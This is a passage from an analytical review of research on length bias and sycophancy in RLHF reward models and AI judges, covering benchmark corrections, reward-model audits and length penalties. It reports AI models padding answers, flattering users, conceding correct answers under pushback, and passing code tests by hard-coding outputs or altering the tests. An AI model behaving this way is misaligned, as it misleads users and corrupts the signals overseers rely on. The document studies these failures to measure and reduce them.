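| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 18.3%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.7%, 23.2% |

Any such correction creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut off a model's answers to questions it handles badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to the answers' shortness and raise the model's score to compensate. Dubois and colleagues discouraged this with a mild penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model's quality first.

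They then compared the leaderboard with Chatbot Arena's rankings from human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 when they controlled for length in GPT-4's judgments. The Arena votes still reflected any preference the voters had for length, so if GPT-4 had shared exactly that preference, removing it from GPT-4's side alone should have lowered the correlation. The increase suggests that GPT-4 had been giving length more weight than the voters did. The evidence is not strong, since the correlation was already high and the difference has a *p*-value of 0.07.

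The models that lost the most places were open models trained with RLHF, while proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, tended to gain. One version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's preference for length. RLHF could have caused this without anyone intending it. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, found that policies fared better under length control when their reward models were better at choosing a concise good answer over a verbose bad one.

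Hu and colleagues object that length control overcorrects, because it gave GPT-4's concise answers a win rate of 35.2% when people preferred them only 10.8% of the time. But the people were choosing between a short answer and a longer one, while the adjusted figure estimates the win rate if the lengths were equal. We would expect the two figures to differ if length affected the judge's choices, for good reasons or bad. The objection is sounder as a warning about how the adjusted score is used. Like the length control on OpenAI's Reddit summaries, the regression also removes the reward for useful detail, so a high adjusted score does not mean that people will like a model's short answers.

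As an alternative, Hu and colleagues proposed matching lengths before the comparison. They prepared reference answers in five ranges, each 200 words wide, and compared every answer with a reference from its own range. They then reexamined the Tulu 2 models. On the ordinary benchmark, DPO had raised the win rate by 4.7 points for the smallest model and 8.3 for the largest. With lengths matched, the gains were 3.2 and 7.0 points, or roughly 70% to 85% of the original improvement. The judge's preference for length therefore accounted for only part of the gain from DPO. The estimate is rough, because the ranges are wide and GPT-4 both wrote all the references and judged the results.

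In 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced its own method, called style control, which adjusts for the effects of length and formatting on human votes.

### Judges tested in 2025

More recent judges differ in their preferences. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on 50 pairs of answers. Each pair had a base answer and an expanded version meant to elaborate without adding new facts. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one, so 0 is neutral. The "combined" prompt told the judge to reason step by step and score the answers on five criteria, and each pair was judged in both orders.

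| Judge | Simple prompt | Combined prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 |

Three of the five judges favoured length under the simple prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards concision. With 50 pairs, each score has a standard error of up to 0.14, so Claude's could easily be zero. The preference is clear for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro. There is also a flaw in the materials, because in 16 of the 50 pairs the supposed expansion came out shorter than the base answer. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, but they are no longer tests of added filler. (One of the paper's headline claims still has all five judges preferring concision, which its corrected figures contradict.)

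The judges could recognise when an answer was more complete. On 25 further pairs of a full answer and a version cut to about 40% of its length, they chose the full answer between 88% and 100% of the time.

The combined prompt turned Claude's slight preference for concision into a slight preference for length. It also raised Claude's agreement with human raters on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%. The two changes may be unrelated, since Claude also declared far fewer ties under that prompt. But one of the five criteria was completeness, and a judge scoring completeness will probably favor elaboration more, as human raters did when their instructions mentioned depth or detail.

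Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of these judges. Four of the five strongly preferred content with headings, bullet points and bold type to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. GPT-4o's score was +0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This human check was very small, and one of the annotators was Soumik. All these experiments ran between April and June 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

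## Does the definition of sycophancy cover padding?

In October 2023, Sharma and colleagues adopted a definition of sycophancy as seeking human approval "in unwanted ways". This covers a model that pads its answers because raters like long ones. Their experiments would not detect such a model, because they measured whether assistants sided with the user, and a model can pad every answer without doing that.

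Whether we call padding sycophancy matters because padding and agreement differ in whether the answer depends on who is asking, whose approval it wins, and how the behavior affects accuracy. They may also begin at different points in training, although the evidence on that is harder to interpret.

### Answers that change with the user

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In some prompts, the user asked for comments on an argument, poem or maths solution and claimed to like or dislike it. In others, the user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a question, or credited a famous poem to the wrong poet.

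The assistants were more positive about texts that the user liked. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%, even though the user said they were unsure.

These tests keep the task the same and change only what the user reveals, so a good answer should stay the same. They would not detect padding, because a model that adds a needless paragraph adds it whether the user likes or dislikes the poem.

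Padding and agreement also require a reward model to learn different things. It can reward length based on the answer alone, but to reward agreement it has to infer the user's opinion from the prompt and compare the answer with it. The same reward model could therefore favour opposite answers to the same question, depending on what each user believes. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, this is not a bias towards one side of a debate.

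### The user and the rater

The rater whose approval earns the reward is sometimes also the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by researchers at Meta, examined three datasets that differ in this respect. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment, created to study diverse values, comes from annotators in five countries.

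OpenAI has also trained on ratings from ChatGPT's users. After a 2025 update made ChatGPT too flattering, the company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the change. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the passage on his blog.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might reward agreement. The rater may find an agreeing answer kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's opinion, or may share the user's mistaken belief and choose the answer that seems true. The second reason should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, so the researchers conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models, though they did not test this.

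Length bias can occur without such overlap between user and rater. In OpenAI's early work, raters tended to favour longer summaries of Reddit posts written by strangers.

### Twenty-three features and no word count

To find out what raters reward, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. For each feature *i*, the value φᵢ is 1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were about equal. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

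$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \varphi_i\right)$$

The weight αᵢ measures how much a feature matters when the answers are otherwise alike. The method starts by assuming that each weight is probably near zero, which limits how much chance patterns in the data affect the estimates.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on 1,000 held-out pairs, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No feature moved the predicted preference more than about 6 percentage points from 50%. Raters favored truthful responses as well as ones that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis.

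The preference for longer answers in the WebGPT labels was no larger than six points. If agreement has an effect of about that size, a policy could in principle exploit it as thoroughly as length.

None of the 23 features is length, but three of the questions GPT-4 answered are related to it. One was which answer is more concise, meaning that it uses fewer unnecessary words and stays on topic. The other two were which answer is more thorough and exhaustive, and which gives more useful, relevant and interesting information. These questions could separate useful content from waste better than a word count can, if GPT-4 judged them well. But GPT-4 might still have rated a paragraph of careful-sounding generalities as thorough.

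Leaving length out could also distort the weight on agreement. If answers that agreed with the user tended to be longer, some of the apparent reward for agreement would be a reward for length. Sharma and colleagues checked for hidden influences by refitting the regression with one feature removed at a time, and agreement stayed near the top. The large reward model could also use length, yet it predicted the raters' choices hardly any better than the regression did, so length probably added little to what the 23 features already captured.

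### Long falsehoods against short corrections

One of Sharma and colleagues' most striking results mixes agreement with elaboration. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that carrots improve night vision, and had a user state each one and ask for a comment. They then compared three kinds of reply:

- a bare correction, which was a single sentence of five to seven words, such as "That seems wrong to me"
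- an explained correction, which was a paragraph refuting the belief
- a sycophantic reply, which was a paragraph defending the belief.

To make the sycophantic replies persuasive, the researchers had a model write 4,096 of them for each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best.

The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. But it usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply. Even for the misconceptions that Claude 2 was most likely to accept as true, the sycophantic reply scored higher only 45% of the time.

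The sycophantic reply's 95% success rate therefore depended mostly on how little the bare correction offered. Adding an explanation to the correction cut that rate by about half or more, although both corrections contradicted the user's belief equally. The drop doesn't measure padding, because an explanation is useful. Someone who believes that carrots improve night vision learns almost nothing from "That seems wrong to me", so even a judge who cared only about content would want an explanation.

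Sharma and colleagues did not run two comparisons that would separate the influence of agreement from that of length. Comparing a bare correction with a bare agreement, such as "Yes, that's right", would isolate the reward for agreeing. Comparing the same correction with a paragraph-long one that explains nothing would isolate the reward for length.

Length may also have affected the fairer comparison between two paragraphs. The paper gives no average lengths, but each sycophantic paragraph was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The researchers describe no such selection for the corrections. If the reward model gave longer text higher scores, the sycophantic paragraphs may have been longer than the corrections, and the 45% would then partly reflect length and polish.

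A better test of whether truthfulness suffers comes from another part of the experiment, where every candidate was an attempt at a persuasive paragraph. The researchers again sampled 4,096 replies from a model instructed to defend the misconception, and some refuted it anyway. A perfect selector, which always chose a truthful reply when one existed, would have left about 25% of the hardest misconceptions with a sycophantic answer. Selecting with Claude 2's reward model left about 75%. For roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, a truthful reply was available but the reward model scored a false one higher. The truthful replies may have been few and badly written, since the model had been told to defend the misconception, but this result does not come from comparing a persuasive paragraph with a bare one-line correction.

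Crowdworkers made similar choices. Five of them judged each pair of paragraphs, and they usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up. Some may have shared the belief, but they had not stated it themselves, and nobody was flattering them. Their mistakes look more like those of the raters who missed errors in assertive answers, so in this respect the test is closer to the evidence on length and style than its name suggests.

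Padding, by contrast, can consist entirely of true statements, and mostly wastes the reader's time.

### When agreement is deserved

Agreeing with a user's true claim can be appropriate, just as a long answer can be when the length adds information. Agreeing with a false claim is comparable to padding. A count of how often raters preferred agreement can't be used on its own to separate agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones.

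The Meta researchers therefore recorded whether each user's claim deserved agreement. An AI judge sorted answers into seven types, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched human labellers' judgments on 92% of 299 test items. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

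| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Among the remaining pairs, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Zhao and colleagues' figures for Anthropic's data imply that the longer answer also won about 59% of pairs with unequal lengths. The labels in Anthropic's data seem to favour agreement and length about equally, but the two samples differ, and neither study controlled for the quality the other measured. Some of the same pairs could be contributing to both figures.

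Much of the agreement was with valid claims. For valid factual claims, the gap in favor of agreement was 14.5 points in Anthropic's data and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred answers that pushed back.

The Chatbot Arena figure fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, since voters there rate answers to their own prompts. But across all claims, the gap was a little smaller in Chatbot Arena than in Anthropic's data. The datasets also differ in their instructions and mix of claims, so comparing them is a poor test of the conjecture. As the importance of the claim rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data.

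*From Preference Data to Personalization* argues that these results weaken the simple account in which raters generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. That is fair, but it contradicts Sharma and colleagues less than it may appear to, because both papers found a modest preference for agreement in Anthropic's data. They differ more over how much of that preference was mistaken. Even a justified preference can do harm, since, as the Meta researchers note, raters who reward agreement with valid claims may teach a model that agreement in general earns reward. A reward model could learn to value length itself in the same way, from raters who only wanted the information in longer answers.

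### Before anyone has rated an answer

The strongest argument for treating agreement and padding as separate is that models may start agreeing with users before they are trained on human ratings. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models repeated a user's stated opinion. Larger models did so more often, and models without RLHF did so about as often as models with it. Perez and colleagues thought this was perhaps to be expected, because internet text includes many conversations between people with similar views.

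Readers disagreed about what the result showed. *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, a post about changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations, cited it as evidence that both model size and RLHF increase sycophancy. Others objected that it showed an effect of size but no clear effect of RLHF. They argued that a model that continues an opinionated text with similar opinions is predicting text correctly and need not be seeking anyone's approval.

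Another post, *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, disputed the finding itself. Its author found it strange that a model trained only to predict text would be so confident that the assistant in a dialogue shared the user's opinion. On one of the same tests, OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy, while two of OpenAI's fine-tuned models showed a lot. The disagreement probably comes from differences between the companies' models, since the author's results were similar when the test was repeated with a prompt and scoring method closer to Anthropic's.

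Yao and colleagues' more recent study of open models suggests that a base model can learn from ordinary text to echo an opinion, but that backing down when challenged seems to depend more on later training.

Sharma and colleagues also found some sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning. Biased feedback and repetition of the user's mistakes then increased during training. But when they used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, repetition of mistakes and deference to wrong suggestions both decreased. They argue, rightly, that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have trained it out. Still, the effect on sycophancy was mixed, whereas Singhal and colleagues found that answers grew longer under almost every version of PPO and DPO they tried on helpfulness data.

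Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed result. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's reply, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. They then scored the answers with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-*N* sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT model.

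Agreement therefore raises the reward on some prompts and lowers it on others, and correction scored higher on most of them. Length is rewarded more consistently, at least in some reward models. The correlation of 0.72 between length and reward in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT model suggests that shorter answers scored higher on few prompts.

Length bias can also come from several sources. Of the three datasets behind Singhal and colleagues' results, only WebGPT used hired raters, and RLCD used no raters at all. DPO and GRPO can also lengthen answers even when the labels don't favor longer ones.

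### Two signs of quality

One reply is that where the habits begin matters little if training strengthens both for the same reason. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies verbosity and sycophancy together, along with excessive politeness and formatting tricks. A single score cannot represent everything people want from an answer, so the reward model relies on a few features that usually accompany good ones. Long answers are often more complete, and answers that agree with the user are often right. A policy can produce either feature more easily than a better answer.

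Wang and colleagues place sycophancy at a "higher semantic level" because a model has to understand an opinion to support it. They also cite tests in which larger models were more sycophantic, apparently because they were better at inferring what the user believed. A model can pad an answer without doing either. The survey's classification is a reasonable way to organise these findings, but it doesn't test whether sycophancy and padding share a cause.

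Shapira and colleagues' mathematics gives the reply more substance, because their main result applies to any trait an answer can have. Let *p* be the share of the SFT model's answers with the trait. Let *m*₁ be the average of *e* raised to the power *r*/β among answers with the trait, and *m*₀ the average among answers without it, where *r* is the reward and β the strength of the KL penalty. If training reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the share of answers with the trait changes by

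$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

The trait, whether it is agreement with a false belief or a redundant closing paragraph, becomes more common whenever *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. Because of the exponential, a few answers with very high rewards can make the trait more common even if answers with it score worse on average.

The formula also suggests why padding may be harder to avoid than sycophancy. Suppose *m*₁ is five times *m*₀. A trait that appears in half of the SFT model's answers will then appear in 83% after training, but one that appears in 2% will reach only 9%. If the SFT model nearly always gives the right answer, whatever the user believes, training has little sycophancy to amplify. Nothing similar limits padding, because the SFT model might well have written a slightly longer version of almost any answer.

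However, the calculation takes the reward as given. Shapira and colleagues stress that optimization can amplify a bias but does not create it, so the same growth could come from an evaluator's mistake, a synthetic dataset or a badly fitted reward model. All three count as reward hacking when the answers don't improve, but only the evaluator's mistake clearly involves human approval.

The broad definition of sycophancy as approval-seeking is awkward to apply to padding. A policy that pads because hired raters liked long answers is seeking approval, but one that writes the same padded answer because its reward model learned from RLCD is not, since no person approved of anything. Conversely, a base model that echoes the user's opinion shows agreement sycophancy without any training on approval. Approval-seeking depends on how a habit arose, while agreement sycophancy depends on how an answer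 relates to the user's views. Even the broader uses of the word that Shapira and colleagues list, such as emotional validation, avoiding pushback and undeserved praise, concern how a model treats the user. Padding belongs with them only if human approval produced it, which we cannot determine from the length of an answer.

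## Do the two biases occur together, and can one be removed alone?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 only partly support the idea that padding and agreement both come from optimizing for an evaluator's approval. If they do, a reward model that overvalues one should tend to overvalue the other, and correcting one might reduce both. Exploits based on length and on agreement do leave similar traces inside a reward model. But some reward models overvalue length without overvaluing agreement, and length bias is much easier to correct. In one training run, a penalty that shortened answers also made the model less accurate and had no clear effect on sycophancy.

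### A detector trained on one bias

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) provides the best evidence that the two biases have something in common. Beigi, Jin and colleagues trained two models against each other. The first, the Hacker, starts as an SFT model and is trained with PPO to get high scores from a fixed reward model. The second, the Auditor, is a small network trained to distinguish exploitative answers from good ones. Its input is the reward model's internal activations, the numbers that the reward model reduces to a single score in its last step.

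For each answer, the Auditor estimates the probability *A* that the answer is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is

$$r(x,y) + 0.5 \log A(x,y)$$

minus the usual KL penalty. The second term is zero if the Auditor is certain that the answer is genuine, and costs the Hacker 1.15 points if *A* is 0.1. The Hacker therefore looks for exploits that the Auditor misses, and the Auditor then trains on them. Its examples of genuine answers are the preferred answers in a preference dataset. Its examples of exploits are Hacker answers that outscored the preferred answer, especially those whose activations differed from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction.

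After this contest, the researchers freeze the Auditor and use it in ordinary PPO, where the reward becomes *r* × *A*² for sycophancy and length. An answer with an *A* of 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and one with an *A* of 0.2 keeps 4%.

Beigi and colleagues ran the procedure on sycophancy, length and code gaming, in which a model passes programming tests by hard-coding the expected outputs or altering the tests. They measured sycophancy with Sharma and colleagues' test of whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees, and they measured length in tokens. The first table shows how well each Auditor recognised each kind of exploit, measured by AUC. This is the probability that the Auditor gives a random genuine answer a higher *A* than a random exploit, so 0.5 is chance.

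| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Length | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Code gaming | 0.55–0.62 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.84 |

An Auditor trained on length bias detected sycophancy almost as well as it detected length bias, and one trained on sycophancy detected length bias almost as well as sycophancy. Transfer to and from code gaming was little better than chance. The second table shows how policies behaved after PPO with each Auditor.

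| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Average length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 tokens | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 tokens | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 tokens | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 tokens | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 tokens | 21.4% |

The SFT model's sycophancy rate was 36.2%, so ordinary PPO had added about 36 points. The Auditor trained on length removed 30 of those points without any training on sycophancy.

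However, the Auditor trained on code gaming cut the sycophancy rate by about 18 points and removed about half of the added length, although it could barely recognise either exploit. This is probably because any Auditor multiplies rewards by a number below 1, which makes them smaller relative to the KL penalty and so keeps the policy closer to the SFT model. In a separate comparison by Beigi and colleagues, PPO with a KL penalty and no Auditor had a sycophancy rate of 57.6% and an average length of 271 tokens, not far from the results with the code-gaming Auditor. Much of the reduction therefore probably comes from staying closer to the SFT model. The 13-point difference between the length and code-gaming Auditors is a better estimate of how much recognising length exploits reduced sycophancy.

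The detection results also have another possible explanation. The genuine examples came from a dataset and the exploits came from the Hacker, so the Auditor may partly have learned to recognise text from a heavily optimized policy. Such a detector would transfer well between two tasks in ordinary prose and poorly to code. Beigi and colleagues drew the prompts for both kinds of example from the same distribution, but the answers still came from different sources.

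The Hackers' own behaviour suggests less overlap. Training a Hacker on length raised its sycophancy rate only from 36.2% to 41.8%, whereas training one on code gaming raised it to 58.7%. If padding and deferring to users were the same habit, training on length should have raised sycophancy more than training on code gaming did. The starting figures suggest that all these transfer results come from one model, Llama-2-7B, and the tables give no margins of error.

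### Edited answers and human preferences

A detector can show that two exploits resemble each other inside a reward model, but not whether the model rewards length or agreement more than people do. To test this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length, agreement with the user or vagueness, and then rewrite the result to reduce that feature. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

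The researchers collected judgments from three people on each of 100 pairs per feature. The length questions came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, and the researchers judged those pairs themselves.

They then compared the human majority's choices with those of four reward models and three AI judges:

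- People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models preferred it in 60.1%. AI judges also favoured length more than people did.
- People preferred the more agreeable version about half the time. The reward models did so slightly less often, and the AI judges did so about 75% to 85% of the time.
- The reward models preferred the vaguer version about 61% of the time, well above the human rate, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

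The reward models thus overvalued length by about 26 points without overvaluing agreement, while the AI judges overvalued both. This is good evidence that an evaluator can have one bias without the other. But all four reward models were trained on the same collection of preference data, so they are closer to one case than four. The agreeable versions mostly validated the user's perspective and echoed their wording, which is a milder form of sycophancy than defending a false belief.

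The length comparison comes close to testing padding directly, which the human studies of 2023 did not do, and people usually preferred the shorter version. But the longer versions sometimes added information. In the paper's example, the longer answer about exercise adds details about jogging, duration and stress hormones. It is also written in much stiffer prose, so people may have disliked the writing as much as the length.

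Results for individual pairs are less reliable than these overall rates. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, although they favoured agreement about as often as people did. The reported agreement rates imply that the three raters were unanimous on only about 22% of the sycophancy pairs and 16% of the length pairs, even after the researchers excluded ties and three-way splits. Three raters choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time. Raters could also call a tie, which makes unanimity rarer, but their verdicts on any one pair were clearly noisy.

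Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the biases by training the reward models on new pairs in which an exaggerated answer always lost. Training against length lowered the models' preference for longer answers by 15.2 points. Training against sycophancy lowered their preference for agreement by 7.9 points, but the margin of error includes no change. It also raised their disagreement with the human majority from 40.6% to 44.4%. These models had not favoured agreement more than people did, so there was little to correct.

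### Subtracting a bias from a reward model

Fein and colleagues tested a simpler correction on five reward models. For length, they took maths problems with a concise correct solution and a verbose one, and averaged the reward model's activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *p* in the space of activations that stands for verbosity. If *h* is the activation for a new answer, the corrected activation is

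$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

which removes the part of *h* that lies along *p* and leaves everything else. The reward model then computes its score from *h*′. For sycophancy, the researchers used answers that agreed with the user's suggestion and answers that did not.

The table shows the results before and after each correction. The length column gives the share of maths problems on which the reward model preferred a verbose correct answer to an incorrect one of ordinary length. The other columns show how often it favoured the user's suggested answer when that answer was wrong and when it was right, as a simple average over four sets of questions.

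| Reward model | Verbose correct answer preferred | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a right user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 83.7% → 46.6% | 67.3% → 64.4% | 43.5% → 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 45.6% → 34.8% | 47.3% → 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 25.8% → 18.3% | 43.6% → 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | 51.9% → 50.1% | 81.8% → 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 29.3% → 24.5% | 39.2% → 26.5% |

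The length correction reduced bias both for and against verbose answers. The four newer models had penalised verbose answers, and the correction made them more accurate on those answers, clearly so for three of the four, while hardly changing their accuracy on concise ones. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which is also a success because its apparent accuracy had come from the answers' length. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

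In every model, the sycophancy correction reduced agreement with correct users more than agreement with incorrect users. The effect was worst in AllenAI-Llama-8B, which agreed with incorrect users about as often as before, while its agreement with correct users fell to about a third of its previous rate.

This makes sense if the reward model represents agreement in a fairly simple way, but not mistaken agreement. Whether agreement is warranted depends on the facts of each question. Fein and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on the activations. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, a classifier separated long answers from short ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996, and removing a single direction lowered this to 0.509, about chance. But classifiers trained to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.77 before any removal, depending on the reward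 model, so there was no clear direction to remove.

Results from Beigi and colleagues fit this difference in complexity. Their Auditor needed about 25 million parameters to detect length exploits well and about 35 million to detect sycophancy well.

However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to sycophancy. In the length test, the verbose answer was never more correct than the concise one, so ignoring length did not make a reward model less accurate. The agreement test included cases where agreeing was right. If the length test included questions where the longer answer is better because it covers more, the length correction might also reduce accuracy. The "right user" column also covers only questions that the reward model had got wrong on its own. The model had no basis for identifying those users as right, so part of what it lost was a useful tendency to agree with users on questions it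 could not judge correctly itself.

### Shorter answers that take the user's side

The biases also differ in answers written by chat models. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares three authors with the work on linear corrections, examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. An AI judge labelled whether each answer endorsed the poster anyway.

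After the researchers controlled for the model and the prompt, endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter, or roughly 20 words (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0 characters). This may be because it takes more explanation and tact to tell people they behaved badly than to tell them they did nothing wrong. When the researchers asked the models for a simple verdict on who was at fault, endorsement had no reliable association with length (a difference of 15.0 characters, with an interval that just includes zero). The link therefore seems to depend on how models write advice, and may not hold for other kinds of question.

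This result is compatible with the Auditor's success in transferring between length and sycophancy. The Auditor checked for signs that an answer had earned more reward than it deserved, while the Reddit analysis measured which features occur together in a model's ordinary answers. A reward model can overvalue both length and agreement even if agreeing answers tend to be shorter.

A little algebra shows how the two would interact. Suppose a reward model adds *b* points for each token and *c* points for endorsing the user, and that endorsing answers are *d* tokens shorter on average. Then endorsing the user changes the reward by

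$$c - bd$$

If *b* and *c* are both positive, the two biases oppose each other, because a policy that endorses the user earns less reward for length. Subtracting a penalty of λ points per token changes the expression to *c* − *bd* + λ*d*, which makes endorsement more attractive. In the Reddit data, *d* is about 31 tokens, assuming a typical four characters per token. A penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens would therefore raise the reward for endorsement by about 2.5 points relative to criticism.

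The other results are consistent with this reasoning. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured something like *b* and *c* separately, by changing one feature of an answer at a time, and found that reward models exceeded people on *b* but not on *c*. Fein and colleagues found that *b* was easy to subtract because it attached to one simple feature, whereas the right value of *c* changes from question to question. The two biases can therefore share a cause, such as a reward model that relies on easy signs of quality, and still differ in strength and in how hard they are to remove. How they combine can also vary from answer to answer.

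The calculation also implies that a length penalty could make a model more sycophantic, at least when it gives advice. This prediction is based on a correlation, and the model might instead learn to criticise people in fewer words.

### What a length penalty cost

*Reward Bias Substitution* also reports a training run with a length penalty. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with GRPO. The reward came from the reward model listed above as Skywork-Llama-8B, less a penalty:

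$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting four times with different random seeds. The table compares the policies trained with no penalty (λ = 0) and with the strongest penalty (λ = 8).

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
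| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers by a sixth, but the policy also lost about a quarter of its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. The policy stated slightly more confidence, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change. RLHF without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused these changes.

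How often the model gave in to a user's pushback did not change significantly. This suggests that length can be reduced without affecting that kind of sycophancy. The measure doesn't cover endorsing people in personal conflicts, where we would expect an increase based on the Reddit data.

The researchers attribute the damage to what they call reward bias substitution, in which a policy that can no longer raise its reward through length does so through another feature that the reward model overvalues, in this case confidence. This is plausible for the reward model they used, which Fein and colleagues had tested by adding an expression of doubt to some answers. When both answers were wrong, the model preferred the doubtful one at most 10% of the time on any of the four question sets. Adding doubt to the correct answer lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 27 points. Dropping caveats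 therefore helps a policy's reward in two ways, by making the answer shorter and by making it more confident.

Still, stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 0.15, so a shift towards confidence may not be the main problem. The penalty may have reduced accuracy more directly, for example by discouraging the model from working through a question before answering. The form of the penalty may also matter. This run subtracted from the reward, whereas Li and colleagues avoided a loss of performance by multiplying the reward instead. The run is good evidence that a crude length penalty can reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence that any correction for length would.

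### Why a test on fixed answers misses the damage

Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. They check whether it still ranks good answers above bad ones and whether its scores still depend on length. A correction can pass this test and still fail in training, as an invented example shows. Suppose a policy can answer a question in three ways, and the length penalty is 4 points per 100 tokens.

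| Answer | Tokens | Reward before penalty | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with padding | 300 | 11 | −1 |
| Careful | 200 | 10 | 2 |
| Blunt guess | 100 | 9 | 5 |

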